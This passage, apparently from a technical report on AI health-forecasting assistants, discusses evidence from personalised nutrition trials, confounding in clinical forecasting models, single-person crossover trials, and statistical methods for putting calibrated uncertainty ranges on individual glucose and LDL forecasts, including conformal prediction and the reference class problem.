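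The ZOE trial is closer to what a health-forecasting assistant offers. Bermingham, Linenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health*, randomly assigned 347 US adults aged 41 to 70, most of them women, to 18 weeks of ZOE's app or standard US dietary advice. The app scored foods for each user based on their glucose and blood-fat responses to test meals, gut bacteria and health history. App users lost 2.5 kg more than the control group, and their triglycerides (a blood fat) fell by 0.13 mmol/L more. LDL, one of the two main outcomes, differed by only 0.04 mmol/L (about 1.5 mg/dL) between the groups, with an interval from roughly 6 mg/dL lower to 3 mg/dL higher in the app group.

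These results support the programme as a way to lose some weight, but they don't show that the food scores were right for each user. The control group got a leaflet, a video lesson, online resources and check-ins, and Bermingham and colleagues deliberately did not match the two groups for contact or intensity. They say future studies should separate the effect of the programme from that of the scores. A trial could do this by giving everyone the same app and coaching, but showing half of them scores calculated from another user's data.

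LDL did fall by about 8 mg/dL among the 35 users who followed the programme most closely, while it rose by about 3 among the 33 who followed it least. This is much weaker evidence than the main comparison, because users chose how closely to follow the advice, and those who followed it closely may have differed in other ways. The standard deviation of LDL changes was about 19 mg/dL in the first group and 22 in the second, so the figure of 18 in the illustration is realistic.

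Other trials have the same gap. Bermingham and colleagues cite the Personal Diet Study, in which diets based on an algorithm's predictions of glucose responses led to no more weight loss than a standard low-fat diet. In another trial they cite, a diet personalised to glucose responses improved blood glucose and fats more than a Mediterranean diet. But most people on the personalised diet ate less carbohydrate, so advising everyone to cut carbohydrate might have worked as well. Hillesheim and Brennan (2023), in *Distinct patterns of personalised dietary advice delivered by a metabotype framework*, revisit a 12-week trial that grouped people by four blood measures and gave each group its own advice. On average, this advice worked better than population-level guidance, but the trial did not compare it with advice meant for a different group.

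Some researchers have found traits that seem to predict who benefits. *Gene–Diet Interactions in Type 2 Diabetes* includes a two-year trial of 744 people in which a low-protein diet improved fasting insulin more in White participants with a lower genetic risk score (P = 0.02 for the interaction). An assistant could use such a result to narrow its estimate from the average for all dieters to the average for people with a similar score. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect, and it is still an average over the group's members, however narrow the group. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) treats disagreements between such estimates as a problem of choosing the right comparison group.

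### Why an accurate forecaster can fail at "what if"

Even an assistant with millions of users may need trials to learn the effects of diets, because a pattern in its own records can be useful for prediction without showing what a change would do. For example, people who eat a lot of fibre may have lower LDL partly because they also exercise more or weigh less. Fibre intake would then help the assistant estimate a stranger's LDL, but an estimate based on the same records would overstate how much a user's LDL would fall if they ate more fibre.

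A relationship found across people can be reversed within one person. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates, so their average heart rates over a day may well be lower too. But each person's heart rate goes up during exercise. A model fitted to only one daily average per person could wrongly predict that heart rate falls during a run. Researchers need repeated measurements of the same people to learn what happens within a person, and they generally need to control who changes what, and when, to learn what causes it.

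Intensive care provides a clear test of the difference between forecasting and answering "what if". In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the hospital records of 127,332 intensive-care patients to predict the next entry in a record. To forecast an event, the model generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record and uses the share that contain the event as its probability. They tested it on 19 outcomes, such as low blood pressure or the need for a ventilator, and scored it by how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who didn't. Its average score was 0.836, about the same as the 0.834 of the best of 144 models trained specifically on those outcomes.

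The researchers then wrote a drug order into the record and let the model continue from there. For patients with high potassium, they tried insulin, which lowers potassium, and potassium chloride, which adds more. The two orders should have moved the forecast in opposite directions. Instead, the predicted chance that the next potassium reading would be below 5.5 mmol/L rose by 1.8 percentage points with insulin and by 1.3 with potassium chloride. The researchers compared a right and an opposite treatment in four situations, and the opposite treatment never worsened the forecast for the value that doctors were trying to correct.

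The model had learned some real drug effects. It correctly predicted that insulin would make dangerously low glucose more likely, and its forecasts barely changed with a stomach-protecting drug that should have had no effect. Lyu and colleagues attribute the contrast to doctors' reasons for ordering drugs. Doctors order insulin for high potassium because of how ill the patient seems, and much of that judgement never reaches the record, so the model may treat the order as a sign of the patient's condition. This is called confounding by indication. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so confounding distorts predictions of side effects less.

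A different kind of model, a standard method for estimating effects from such records, didn't fix the problem. It got the direction of insulin's effect on potassium wrong, by 11 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy checks wouldn't have exposed the fault. When patients had received one of the drugs, including that information did not improve the model's forecasts, because the drug orders changed them so little. The model also underestimated a known benefit. In a large trial, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third, but in the closest simulation the researchers could build, the model predicted a cut of about 5%.

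The same confusion could easily arise with question B. People often change their diet just after a bad blood test, when their next result is likely to be lower anyway, and some start a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) in the same week. A model trained on their records could learn that LDL falls whenever someone logs a new diet, whatever the diet contains. A developer can test for this with the controls that Lyu and colleagues used. If the assistant predicts a fall in LDL after a switch from olive oil to butter, or from still to sparkling water, its prediction reflects who changes their diet rather than the effect of the change.

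Comparing a model's simulated effects with published trials is another useful check. Lyu and colleagues mention HealthFormer, a model whose developers did this with 41 trial results from outside intensive care. Agreement would show that a model predicts average effects correctly, but not whether it can distinguish one person's response from another's.

### A trial with one participant

A user who wants to know their own response can alternate between two diets and compare the results. Researchers call this an N-of-1 trial, or single-person crossover trial. Senn recommends such trials for chronic or recurring conditions, because they test the same treatment in the same person more than once. For question B, a trial could go like this:

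1. The user picks two diets they can stick to, such as their usual one and one with less saturated fat. They keep medication and exercise as steady as possible.
2. They follow each diet for six weeks, which makes one pair of periods, and toss a coin to decide which diet comes first. They toss again for each later pair. With three pairs there are eight possible orders, by the rule that Senn (2014) gives in a set of lecture slides, and the random order stops a seasonal change from consistently favouring one diet.
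3. They have blood tests only at the end of each period, so that LDL has time to settle after the switch.
4. For each pair, they subtract the LDL result on the usual diet from the result on the new one, then average the differences.

More pairs make the average more precise. The table uses the illustrative noise of 16 mg/dL for the difference between two single tests and assumes independent errors.

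| Pairs of periods | Duration | 95% margin, one test per period | 95% margin, two tests per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | ±31 mg/dL | ±22 mg/dL |
| 2 | 24 weeks | ±22 | ±16 |
| 3 | 36 weeks | ±18 | ±13 |
| 4 | 48 weeks | ±16 | ±11 |

An effect of −12 mg/dL would barely stand out from the noise after almost a year, even with 16 blood tests. The margins are also slightly too narrow, because two samples taken a few days apart may share whatever was unusual about that week. They use a noise figure taken from other people, and would be wider if the assistant had to estimate the noise from the user's own few results. *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention* (Swinton, Hemingway and colleagues, 2018) replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78 when the noise estimate comes from only five people.

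The assistant can improve its estimate by combining the user's results with the group trial. Suppose three pairs with two tests per period give an average difference of −4 mg/dL, with a range from −17 to +9. Combined with the illustrative trial, where the average response was −12 and the standard deviation 8, the best estimate is about −7, with a range from −17 to +3. The user's own data now make up about 60% of the estimate, compared with 21% after a single before-and-after comparison. This user would have good reason to think that the diet works less well for them than for most people, but not that it has no effect.

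The effects of one diet can carry over into the next period. The six-week periods help by giving LDL time to adjust, but a user who has learned to cook with less butter may not fully return to old habits, and any weight they lost may stay off. Both would make the diets' effects look more similar than they are. The user also knows which diet they are on and may exercise more during the one they expect to work. Someone whose doctor is worried about their LDL may reasonably refuse to spend half the year on the old diet.

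Running the same trial with many users would show how much their responses really differ. *Investigating variability in patient response to treatment* (2011) demonstrates that repeated crossovers can separate lasting differences in response from variation between occasions, which an ordinary two-group trial can't do. *Response heterogeneity*, on psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that such trials are rare because they tend to be too long and expensive, and that the effects of some treatments don't wear off between periods. Companies that already send their customers regular blood tests could run these trials more cheaply than most researchers.

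The method works much better for glucose. To test whether eating salad before bread lowers the glucose rise after lunch, a user can eat identical lunches in pairs, tossing a coin to choose the order for the first lunch in each pair and using the other order for the second. In the duplicate-meal study, the difference between two identical meals had a standard deviation of about 15 mg/dL. Ten pairs, which take a month of working days, would therefore give a margin of about ±9 mg/dL, and forty-five pairs would reduce it to about ±4 mg/dL.

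## Putting a range on a personal forecast

Eating the same two lunches ten or forty times narrows the margin of error on the average difference between them. But Question A is about a single reading an hour after a single lunch, so its range has to cover all the variation from one lunch to the next.

### A forecaster that gives reasons but no range

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoAgent*, describe a system in which a language model writes a new statistical analysis for every forecast. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a file with one person's glucose readings, heart rate, activity, meal log and health profile up to the moment of the forecast. The prompt asks for the most accurate forecast possible and leaves the method open. The system then works in a loop:

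1. The model writes a short program, for example to find the person's earlier lunches.
2. A sealed computing environment runs the program and returns the output.
3. The model reads the output and either writes another program or submits its forecast.
4. The submission contains one glucose value for each of four times, from 30 to 120 minutes ahead, with a reason and references to the programs that support it.

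The loop stops after 16 turns at most. A typical forecast took seven programs and about three minutes.

One test case closely resembles question A. A person logged a meal three minutes before the forecast, too recently for the sensor to show any effect. The agent read the person's twelve logged meals, kept the five lunches and dinners with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, and based its forecast on the mean and median of those five responses.

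Sun and colleagues tested the system on nine of the 45 people in a public dataset. Three had normal blood sugar, three were in the prediabetes range and three were in the diabetes range. The agent typically had five and a half days of history and 22 logged meals. They compared it with Chronos-2, a general time-series forecasting model, which also received the meal and activity data. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight) for forecasts 60 minutes ahead.

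| Method | All 1,903 forecasts, mg/dL | 300 forecasts after meals, mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 29.2 | 39.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 23.7 | 31.1 |
| GlucoAgent | 22.1 | 26.5 |

The test included only nine people, and GlucoAgent was modestly more accurate than Chronos-2 overall. Its advantage was larger after meals, but that depended on having data beyond glucose readings. With glucose readings alone, its error after meals was 31.0 mg/dL.

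The submission form has no field for a range. An earlier version let the model add a list of uncertainties and a confidence between 0 and 1, but Sun and colleagues compared the two versions only on how accurate their glucose values were. In the example above, the five earlier meals would show how much this person's response varies, but the user would see only a value near the middle of that range.

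### A rough range from past errors

The published error is enough for a first attempt at a range. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations. For a forecast after a meal, that is 1.645 × 26.5, or about 44 mg/dL. An assistant that predicts 150 mg/dL for question A could give a range of 106 to 194 mg/dL. The top of that range is above 180 mg/dL, a common threshold for high glucose in people with diabetes.

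This calculation uses the same error for every user, but the error after meals varied among the nine participants, with a standard deviation of 9.0 mg/dL. For someone whose error is one standard deviation below the average, ±29 mg/dL would be enough, and ±44 would cover about 99% of readings. For someone whose error is one standard deviation above the average, ±44 would cover only about 78%.

The assumption that errors are normally distributed is also doubtful. Over all 60-minute forecasts, GlucoAgent's average absolute error was 15.2 mg/dL, or 69% of its root-mean-square error. For normally distributed errors, that ratio would be 80%, so very large misses were probably more common than a normal distribution implies. Switching to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and a ratio of 71%, barely changes the 90% range (±43 mg/dL) but widens the 99% range from ±68 to ±86 mg/dL.

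A forecast made at the first bite may be harder to get right than the published figure suggests. Sun and colleagues counted a forecast as "post-meal" if the person had recently eaten enough carbohydrate. Under their formula, a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate counts as recent for about two hours and forty minutes, so in many of these cases glucose would already have been rising or falling when the agent made its forecast.

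### Rebuilding the model on resampled data

Developers who have a model's training data can test how much its prediction for one person depends on who happened to be in the data. The standard method is bootstrapping. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend these steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original data, putting each person back after each draw. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
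2. Build a new model from this sample in exactly the same way as the original.
3. Use the new model to make a prediction for the person in question.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the predictions.

One test of the method used models that estimate the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. In a model built on data from 40,830 patients, someone with an estimated risk of 20% had a range from 15% to 25%. In a model built on a random 500 of those patients, an estimate of 20% had a range from about 0% to 80%. The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this problem, and was slightly higher for the model built on 500 patients.

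These ranges describe uncertainty about the estimate, not about what will happen. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CRASH, an online tool for patients with a traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% range from 47.7% to 69.3%. Far more data could narrow that range to almost nothing, but the patient still wouldn't know which outcome to expect.

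With a continuous outcome such as glucose, the two ranges are easier to confuse because both are in mg/dL. Suppose a user's glucose an hour after similar lunches has a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL (an invented figure), and the assistant uses the average of past readings as its forecast.

| Past lunches | Standard error of the average, mg/dL | Typical error for the next lunch, mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
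| 5 | 11.2 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25.1 |

Resampling the lunches would estimate only the uncertainty in the middle column. If an assistant presented that as a 90% range for the next reading, with 100 lunches it would say "150, give or take 4", and the reading would fall inside that range only about one time in eight. A range for question A must also include the variation between lunches.

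Uncertainty about an estimate can affect a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. But the resampled models give a lopsided spread of risks averaging 4.7%, and based on that average he would not have it.

A biopsy is worthwhile at a risk of *p* if *p* times the benefit of finding a cancer exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A 5% threshold therefore means that he considers the benefit 19 times as large as the harm. Both sides of the comparison change linearly with *p*, so the average of the plausible risks is the right figure to use, however widely they are spread. The switch from 5.1% to 4.7% also does him little harm if it is wrong, because the two choices are almost equally good so close to his threshold.

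The width of the range is more useful for deciding whether to get more information first. If 60% of the resampled risks are below the threshold and 40% above, another test may be worth having. Riley and colleagues think developers should always calculate this uncertainty, though they don't think doctors should always show it to patients.

### Sampling many forecasts

Some models, such as the intensive-care model TWICE, can generate many possible futures for the same person, and their spread can serve as a range for the outcome itself. For a biomarker, a developer could generate 200 forecasts, sort them, and discard the ten lowest and the ten highest. The remaining 180 span a 90% range.

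In *TwinWeaver*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this. They converted the medical histories of 93,054 cancer patients into text and trained a language model on most of them to predict blood biomarkers up to 13 weeks ahead, about the same horizon as question B. The model generates several independent forecasts for each patient, and the system averages them into one, which makes the forecast more stable but discards the spread. Keeping the individual forecasts would take no extra computation, although a developer would need enough of them to estimate the ends of the range.

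This method needs a model whose samples imitate real outcomes. TwinWeaver's model learned from what happened to patients, including fluctuations, so its samples should vary roughly as patients do. GlucoAgent gives its single best estimate each time. If a developer ran it 50 times on the same lunch, the answers might all fall between 145 and 155 because the agent keeps choosing similar methods. That range would measure the agent's consistency, as repeating the question did with Fowler's heart grades, and would give little information about how much the user's glucose varies.

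Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, show how much the accuracy of a range depends on the method used to produce it. They used sensor data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes to forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead, then compared how often the ranges contained the actual reading with how often they were supposed to. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the forecast with different random parts of a neural network switched off and uses the spread of the results, gave ranges that were too narrow. As in the resampling example, that spread reflects uncertainty about the model but leaves out the ordinary variation in glucose. A simple linear method gave ranges that were too wide.

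Evidential regression, in which the network outputs a probability distribution for the next reading, gave the best results. At 30 minutes, the best version's actual coverage differed from its stated coverage by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for the same network with dropout and 12 for the linear method. Its ranges also tended to be wider when the forecast was further off. The correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for dropout.

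A range like this can show a danger that a point forecast misses. In one case, the point forecast stayed above 70 mg/dL while the person's glucose fell below that level, but the range extended below 70 mg/dL and could have triggered a warning. Tan and McBeth trained the models on the first part of each person's record and tested them on the last part, so the test does not show how the ranges would perform for a new user.

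### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts a range around any forecast, including one from a model whose workings the developer can't inspect. It uses the size of past errors and doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* past cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
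2. Forecast each one and record the size of the error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses allowed.
4. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the range.

Suppose an assistant has forecast 19 earlier lunches for one user, with these errors in mg/dL: 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 23, 26, 29, 33, 37, 42, 48 and 71. A 90% range uses the 18th error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. That error is 48, so a forecast of 150 gets a range of 102 to 198.

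The method works because, if the next lunch is the same kind of case as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked by size. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than 48. This assumes that the order of the cases makes no difference, which statisticians call exchangeability.

A 90% range needs at least nine calibration cases, since with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the range becomes infinite. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of lunches that the user might have had. With 19 lunches and independent errors, the true coverage from one set could easily be as low as 77% or as high as 98%. With 199 lunches, it would usually be between 86% and 93%.

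The basic method gives the range for every lunch the same width. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adjusts the width to the expected error. It divides each error by its expected size, then multiplies the value chosen from these ratios by the expected error for the new case. If the chosen value is 1.8, the range is ±27 mg/dL for a familiar sandwich with an expected error of 15 mg/dL, and ±54 mg/dL for a restaurant meal with an expected error of 30 mg/dL.

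The correction was tested on the volumes of two brain regions that change in Alzheimer's disease, measured in about 2,200 people scanned at irregular intervals. A 90% band counted as successful only if it contained all of a person's later measurements. Before the correction, bands from dropout, bootstrapping and quantile regression (which predicts the ends of a range directly) succeeded for fewer than 90% of people, while two other methods gave bands wider than necessary. After the correction, all five methods succeeded for about 90% of people.

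That success was an average over everyone. With one of the corrected models, coverage was below 90% in several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment and Asian participants. Calibrating each group separately fixed this, but it requires enough cases in every group, and coverage for a group still doesn't guarantee coverage for any one member.

The developer of an assistant like GlucoAgent could collect calibration cases by replaying a user's past lunches, giving the agent only the information available before each one. The developer would have to repeat this whenever the system changed. When Sun and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 5 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the 60-minute error rose from 22.1 to 26.6 mg/dL. If errors were normally distributed, 90% ranges calibrated on the first model would cover only about 83% of readings with the second. A new brand of sensor or a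 big change in eating habits could also make past errors a poor guide to future ones.

For question B, collecting nine results at three-month intervals would take more than two years, so the calibration cases have to come from other users. Those cases can support a range for the user's next LDL result, but not for the effect of the diet, which nobody can observe directly.

### When equally accurate models disagree

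Resampling repeats one method on different data, so it can't show what would happen if the developer had chosen another reasonable method. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*. They used five methods to build models from the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep leg vein, of whom 1,146 had one.

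The models had similar AUCs, so they were about equally good at estimating higher risks for patients with a clot than for those without. The table shows their estimates for one patient, with a decision threshold of 2%.

| Method | AUC | This patient's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 2.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% |
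| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% |

The example is less alarming than it looks because the two most extreme estimates come from poorly calibrated models, a problem a developer should notice and correct. The ridge model put every patient in the study above 2%, so its 2.8% doesn't suggest that this patient is at unusually high risk. The other two models nearly agree. For another patient, they gave 36% and 37%, while the random forest gave 3%. The study is better evidence that AUC can't detect poorly calibrated probabilities than that good models disagree widely.

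An earlier study of heart disease in England gives stronger evidence of disagreement. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) built a series of models of ten-year risk from the records of 3.8 million patients. The first model had the same risk factors as QRISK2, the tool English doctors were using at the time. Later models added factors such as anxiety, region and calendar year, and the last also used a different method to fill in missing measurements.

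Among women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model, 95% had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last one. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. English guidelines recommended considering a statin at 10%, so the choice of model could determine whether a doctor offered one. All the models ranked patients about equally well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.87 on a measure similar to AUC.

The largest part of this disagreement came from whether the model accounted for the calendar year. The rate of heart disease was falling by about 4% a year, so a model that ignores the trend will overstate the risk of someone assessed today. The model that includes the trend is better on this point, but a patient who saw only the other model's estimate would have no way of knowing that, even if the estimate came with a narrow range from resampling.

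Developers can check for such disagreement by building several defensible models, discarding the badly calibrated ones, and comparing the remaining models' predictions for the same person. GlucoAgent's method changes from one forecast to the next. Sun and colleagues counted 186 combinations of data, statistical methods and checks in a sample of 576 forecasts. Running the agent several times on the same lunch would show how much its choice of method affects the forecast.

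### What the range leaves out

All these ranges come from past data, so they account for a problem only to the extent that it affected that data. Suppose a user logs a salad but eats pasta. The assistant will put a range around its forecast for the salad and won't widen it to allow for the logging mistake. If the user was equally careless during the calibration lunches, a conformal range already includes some of the resulting error. But if they logged every meal carefully for the first month and then started guessing, the range will be too narrow.

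A similar problem arises when a person is unlike those in the data. Resampling gives wider ranges to people with rare combinations of recorded traits, because the rebuilt models' predictions vary more for them. It can't widen the range for a trait missing from the record, such as unreported insulin use. Pate and colleagues could not assess how much diet or physical activity would have changed their patients' risks, because their database included neither. GlucoAgent's nine test participants were between 27 and 59 years old and all identified as Hispanic or Latino, so the forecast errors measured on them may be a poor guide for an 80-year-old or for people from other backgrounds.

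The range also describes what the sensor will show, so it doesn't account for any constant sensor error. In the Bath trial, the sensor read 16 mg/dL too high on average. With that error, a 90% range of 106 to 194 mg/dL would correspond to about 90 to 178 in the blood.

Developers have to look for these problems separately. An assistant can ask the user to confirm an unusual meal, or detect that glucose is rising when the log is empty. It can compare a few sensor readings with finger-prick tests. It can also count the similar people and meals in its calibration data, and decline to give a range if there are almost none.

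## What it means for a forecast to be calibrated for one person

A range based on past errors can have the right coverage over all users and still be wrong for each of them. Suppose an assistant answers question A with a forecast plus or minus 36 mg/dL for everybody, and calls this a 90% range. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL for users with erratic glucose and 14 mg/dL for steadier users. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range contains about 77% of an erratic user's readings and 99% of a steady user's. With four erratic users for every six steady ones, overall coverage is 90%, but a correct 90% range would be ±49 mg/dL for the erratic users and ±23 mg/dL for the steady ones.

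Worse failures can go unnoticed in the same way. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a real case, in which a method gave a set of possible diagnoses for each image of a skin lesion. Overall, the sets contained the right diagnosis at the target rate, but the rate was higher for ordinary moles and lower for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma.

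"Calibrated for one person" could mean that a user's 90% ranges contain 90% of that user's readings, which the assistant can check by counting. It could also mean that the probability is right for this one lunch or this one heart. The second meaning assumes a single occasion has its own probability, which many statisticians and philosophers doubt.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster estimates the probability of an event in one case by counting how often it happened in similar cases, known as the reference class. But every case belongs to many classes, and their rates can differ. Suppose a user is about to eat a burrito for the first time and asks how likely their glucose is to pass 180 mg/dL. Suppose also that it has passed that level after 10% of this user's lunches and after 40% of the burritos other users have logged. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes the same problem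 with a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's failure rate across all his exams and the whole class's failure rate in statistics are both defensible estimates of his risk, but they differ, and neither uses everything known about Karl and the exam.

Each new fact about a person shrinks the group of people who match, until only that person is left and there is no one else whose outcomes can be counted. Adding more detail therefore doesn't establish whether a forecast is calibrated for that person.

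*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) concludes that people have no unique true risk. The main evidence is a comparison of two models that predict deaths in intensive care. They were about equally accurate over 11,320 patients, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. But for 19.8% of patients, the two predictions were more than 20 points apart. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common.

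Stern also gives an example with six patients, three of whom will have some event. A method splits the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate, and every patient is at high risk under some of them and at low risk under others. Someone who had all nine could separate the patients perfectly by counting their high-risk ratings, because each patient who will have the event gets six and each of the others gets only three. Disagreement between models can therefore be a sign that a better forecast is possible.

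Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, turn this idea into a procedure for two models that predict the same event:

1. Find the people for whom the models differ by more than some tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Separate those for whom the first model is higher from those for whom the second is higher, and take the larger group.
2. Use outcome data to measure how often the event happened in that group. The models' average predictions for the group are more than 5 points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 2.5.
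3. Shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of its error. This improves its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.
4. Repeat until the models disagree about only a few people.

Suppose two models give the same 1,000 users average heart risks of 8% and 14%, and records show that 13% of such people had a heart attack. The first model's predictions for this group then go up by 5 percentage points. Repeated corrections like this must eventually end, because each one lowers the corrected model's Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably good models to within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people, though their formula leaves out a constant factor.

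The procedure guarantees that the models will largely agree, but not that their predictions are correct. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that if it rains on half of all days in no pattern, the records can't show whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether rain was certain on half the days and impossible on the others. They also consider Kasey, one of the few people about whom the corrected models still disagree, but they can't determine Kasey's true probability. Because few people are in this position, it is practical for an organisation to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

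Dawid finds every account of individual risk unsatisfactory, including one that starts with the forecasts and tests them against group frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day looks calibrated if it rains every second day, but fails if someone checks only the odd-numbered days. If two forecasters pass every such test that the available information allows, their forecasts must converge in the long run. But either could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the tests never determine one person's risk. Dawid would keep individual risk as a practical tool, understood as a probability that depends on stated information and comes from a forecaster whose earlier probabilities have matched what happened.

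In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) denies that there is a problem to solve. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some facts about a situation and turns them into a number. The burrito's 10% and 40% come from two methods, and neither is a failed attempt to find the real figure. The user should choose a method that is calibrated on the set of cases they care about. Höltgen accepts that this advice helps less with a few grave decisions, such as a choice of breast cancer treatment, because nobody can count on a method being calibrated over so few cases.

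A forecaster still has to choose the set, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows that no choice covers everyone. A forecast of 20% risk may be calibrated among women and among people over 60, but not among women over 60. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any imperfect model someone could define a group made up only of the people it gets wrong.

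None of these writers thinks data can reveal the one true probability for an individual. Roth and Tolbert's approach is the most useful for a company with millions of forecasts, because it uses a conflict between models to test them in a way that one must fail. Stern's warning still applies to a user whose company has built only one model.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual

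A similar limit applies to ranges, and here there is a theorem. Let X be everything the assistant knows about a new case, Y the outcome, C(X) the range it gives, and α the share of misses allowed. Split conformal prediction, which sets the range from past errors, guarantees average coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data.

The probability here is an average over all the people who might use the assistant. Coverage for each individual would require

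P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x.

Any method that meets the second condition must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every x that has no chance of recurring exactly. Barber and colleagues restate this result and credit it to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

This is because the condition has to hold however X is related to the outcome. If X includes continuous measurements such as weight and glucose, no past user will have exactly the same values as the new one. The data therefore can't rule out that people with exactly these values respond quite differently from people with similar values. A method that guarantees 90% coverage even in that case has to allow for any outcome. One way to do this is to give 90% of users, chosen at random, a range that includes every possible number, and give the rest an empty range. Each user then has exactly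 90% coverage, but neither range tells them anything about their own outcome.

A weaker promise still requires much wider ranges. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of users, without saying in advance which groups matter. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do this with ranges much narrower than those produced by giving everyone a 99% range. Even if the 1% of users whose ranges miss all belong to one group containing a tenth of users, that group still has 90% coverage. With normal errors, a 99% range is 57% wider than a 90% one. Protecting every group with at least 1% of users this way requires a 99.9% range for everyone, which is twice as wide as a 90% one.

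The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold without assumptions. If similar people have similar outcomes, a method can learn from people like the user, and its coverage for individuals improves as data accumulate. This assumption is often reasonable for glucose, but it fails when something important, such as an insulin injection, is missing from the record.

### Calibrating each group separately

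A developer can get a useful guarantee by defining the groups in advance and calibrating the ranges for each one separately. In the opening example, this would give the erratic users ±49 mg/dL and the steady ones ±23 mg/dL. Each group then has at least 90% coverage on average, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues describe a version that in effect gives each person the widest of the ranges for the sufficiently large groups they belong to.

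*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Alzheimer's forecasts, shows what can go wrong. It used data from 400 people in one study and 658 in another. Two models used data from a single visit to forecast brain and cognitive measures 12, 24 and 48 months ahead. A range counted as correct only if every measure fell inside its limits. The researchers tested up to nine attributes, including age, education, disease severity and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. For nearly all the attributes, they named the highest-risk group before looking at the results. With two models and two coverage levels, this gave 68 combinations.

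In 57 of the 68 cases, a standard method's ranges covered too few outcomes in the high-risk group, even though overall coverage was on target. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to ranges calibrated on the whole population. Its detailed results show that those ranges fell short for 44% of high-risk groups, and that ranges calibrated separately for each group did worse, falling short for 71%. The 57 cases are evidently those where at least one of the two methods fell short.

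With population-wide ranges, coverage for groups at high clinical risk was on average 6.1 percentage points too low (interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall across demographic groups was zero, but coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education.

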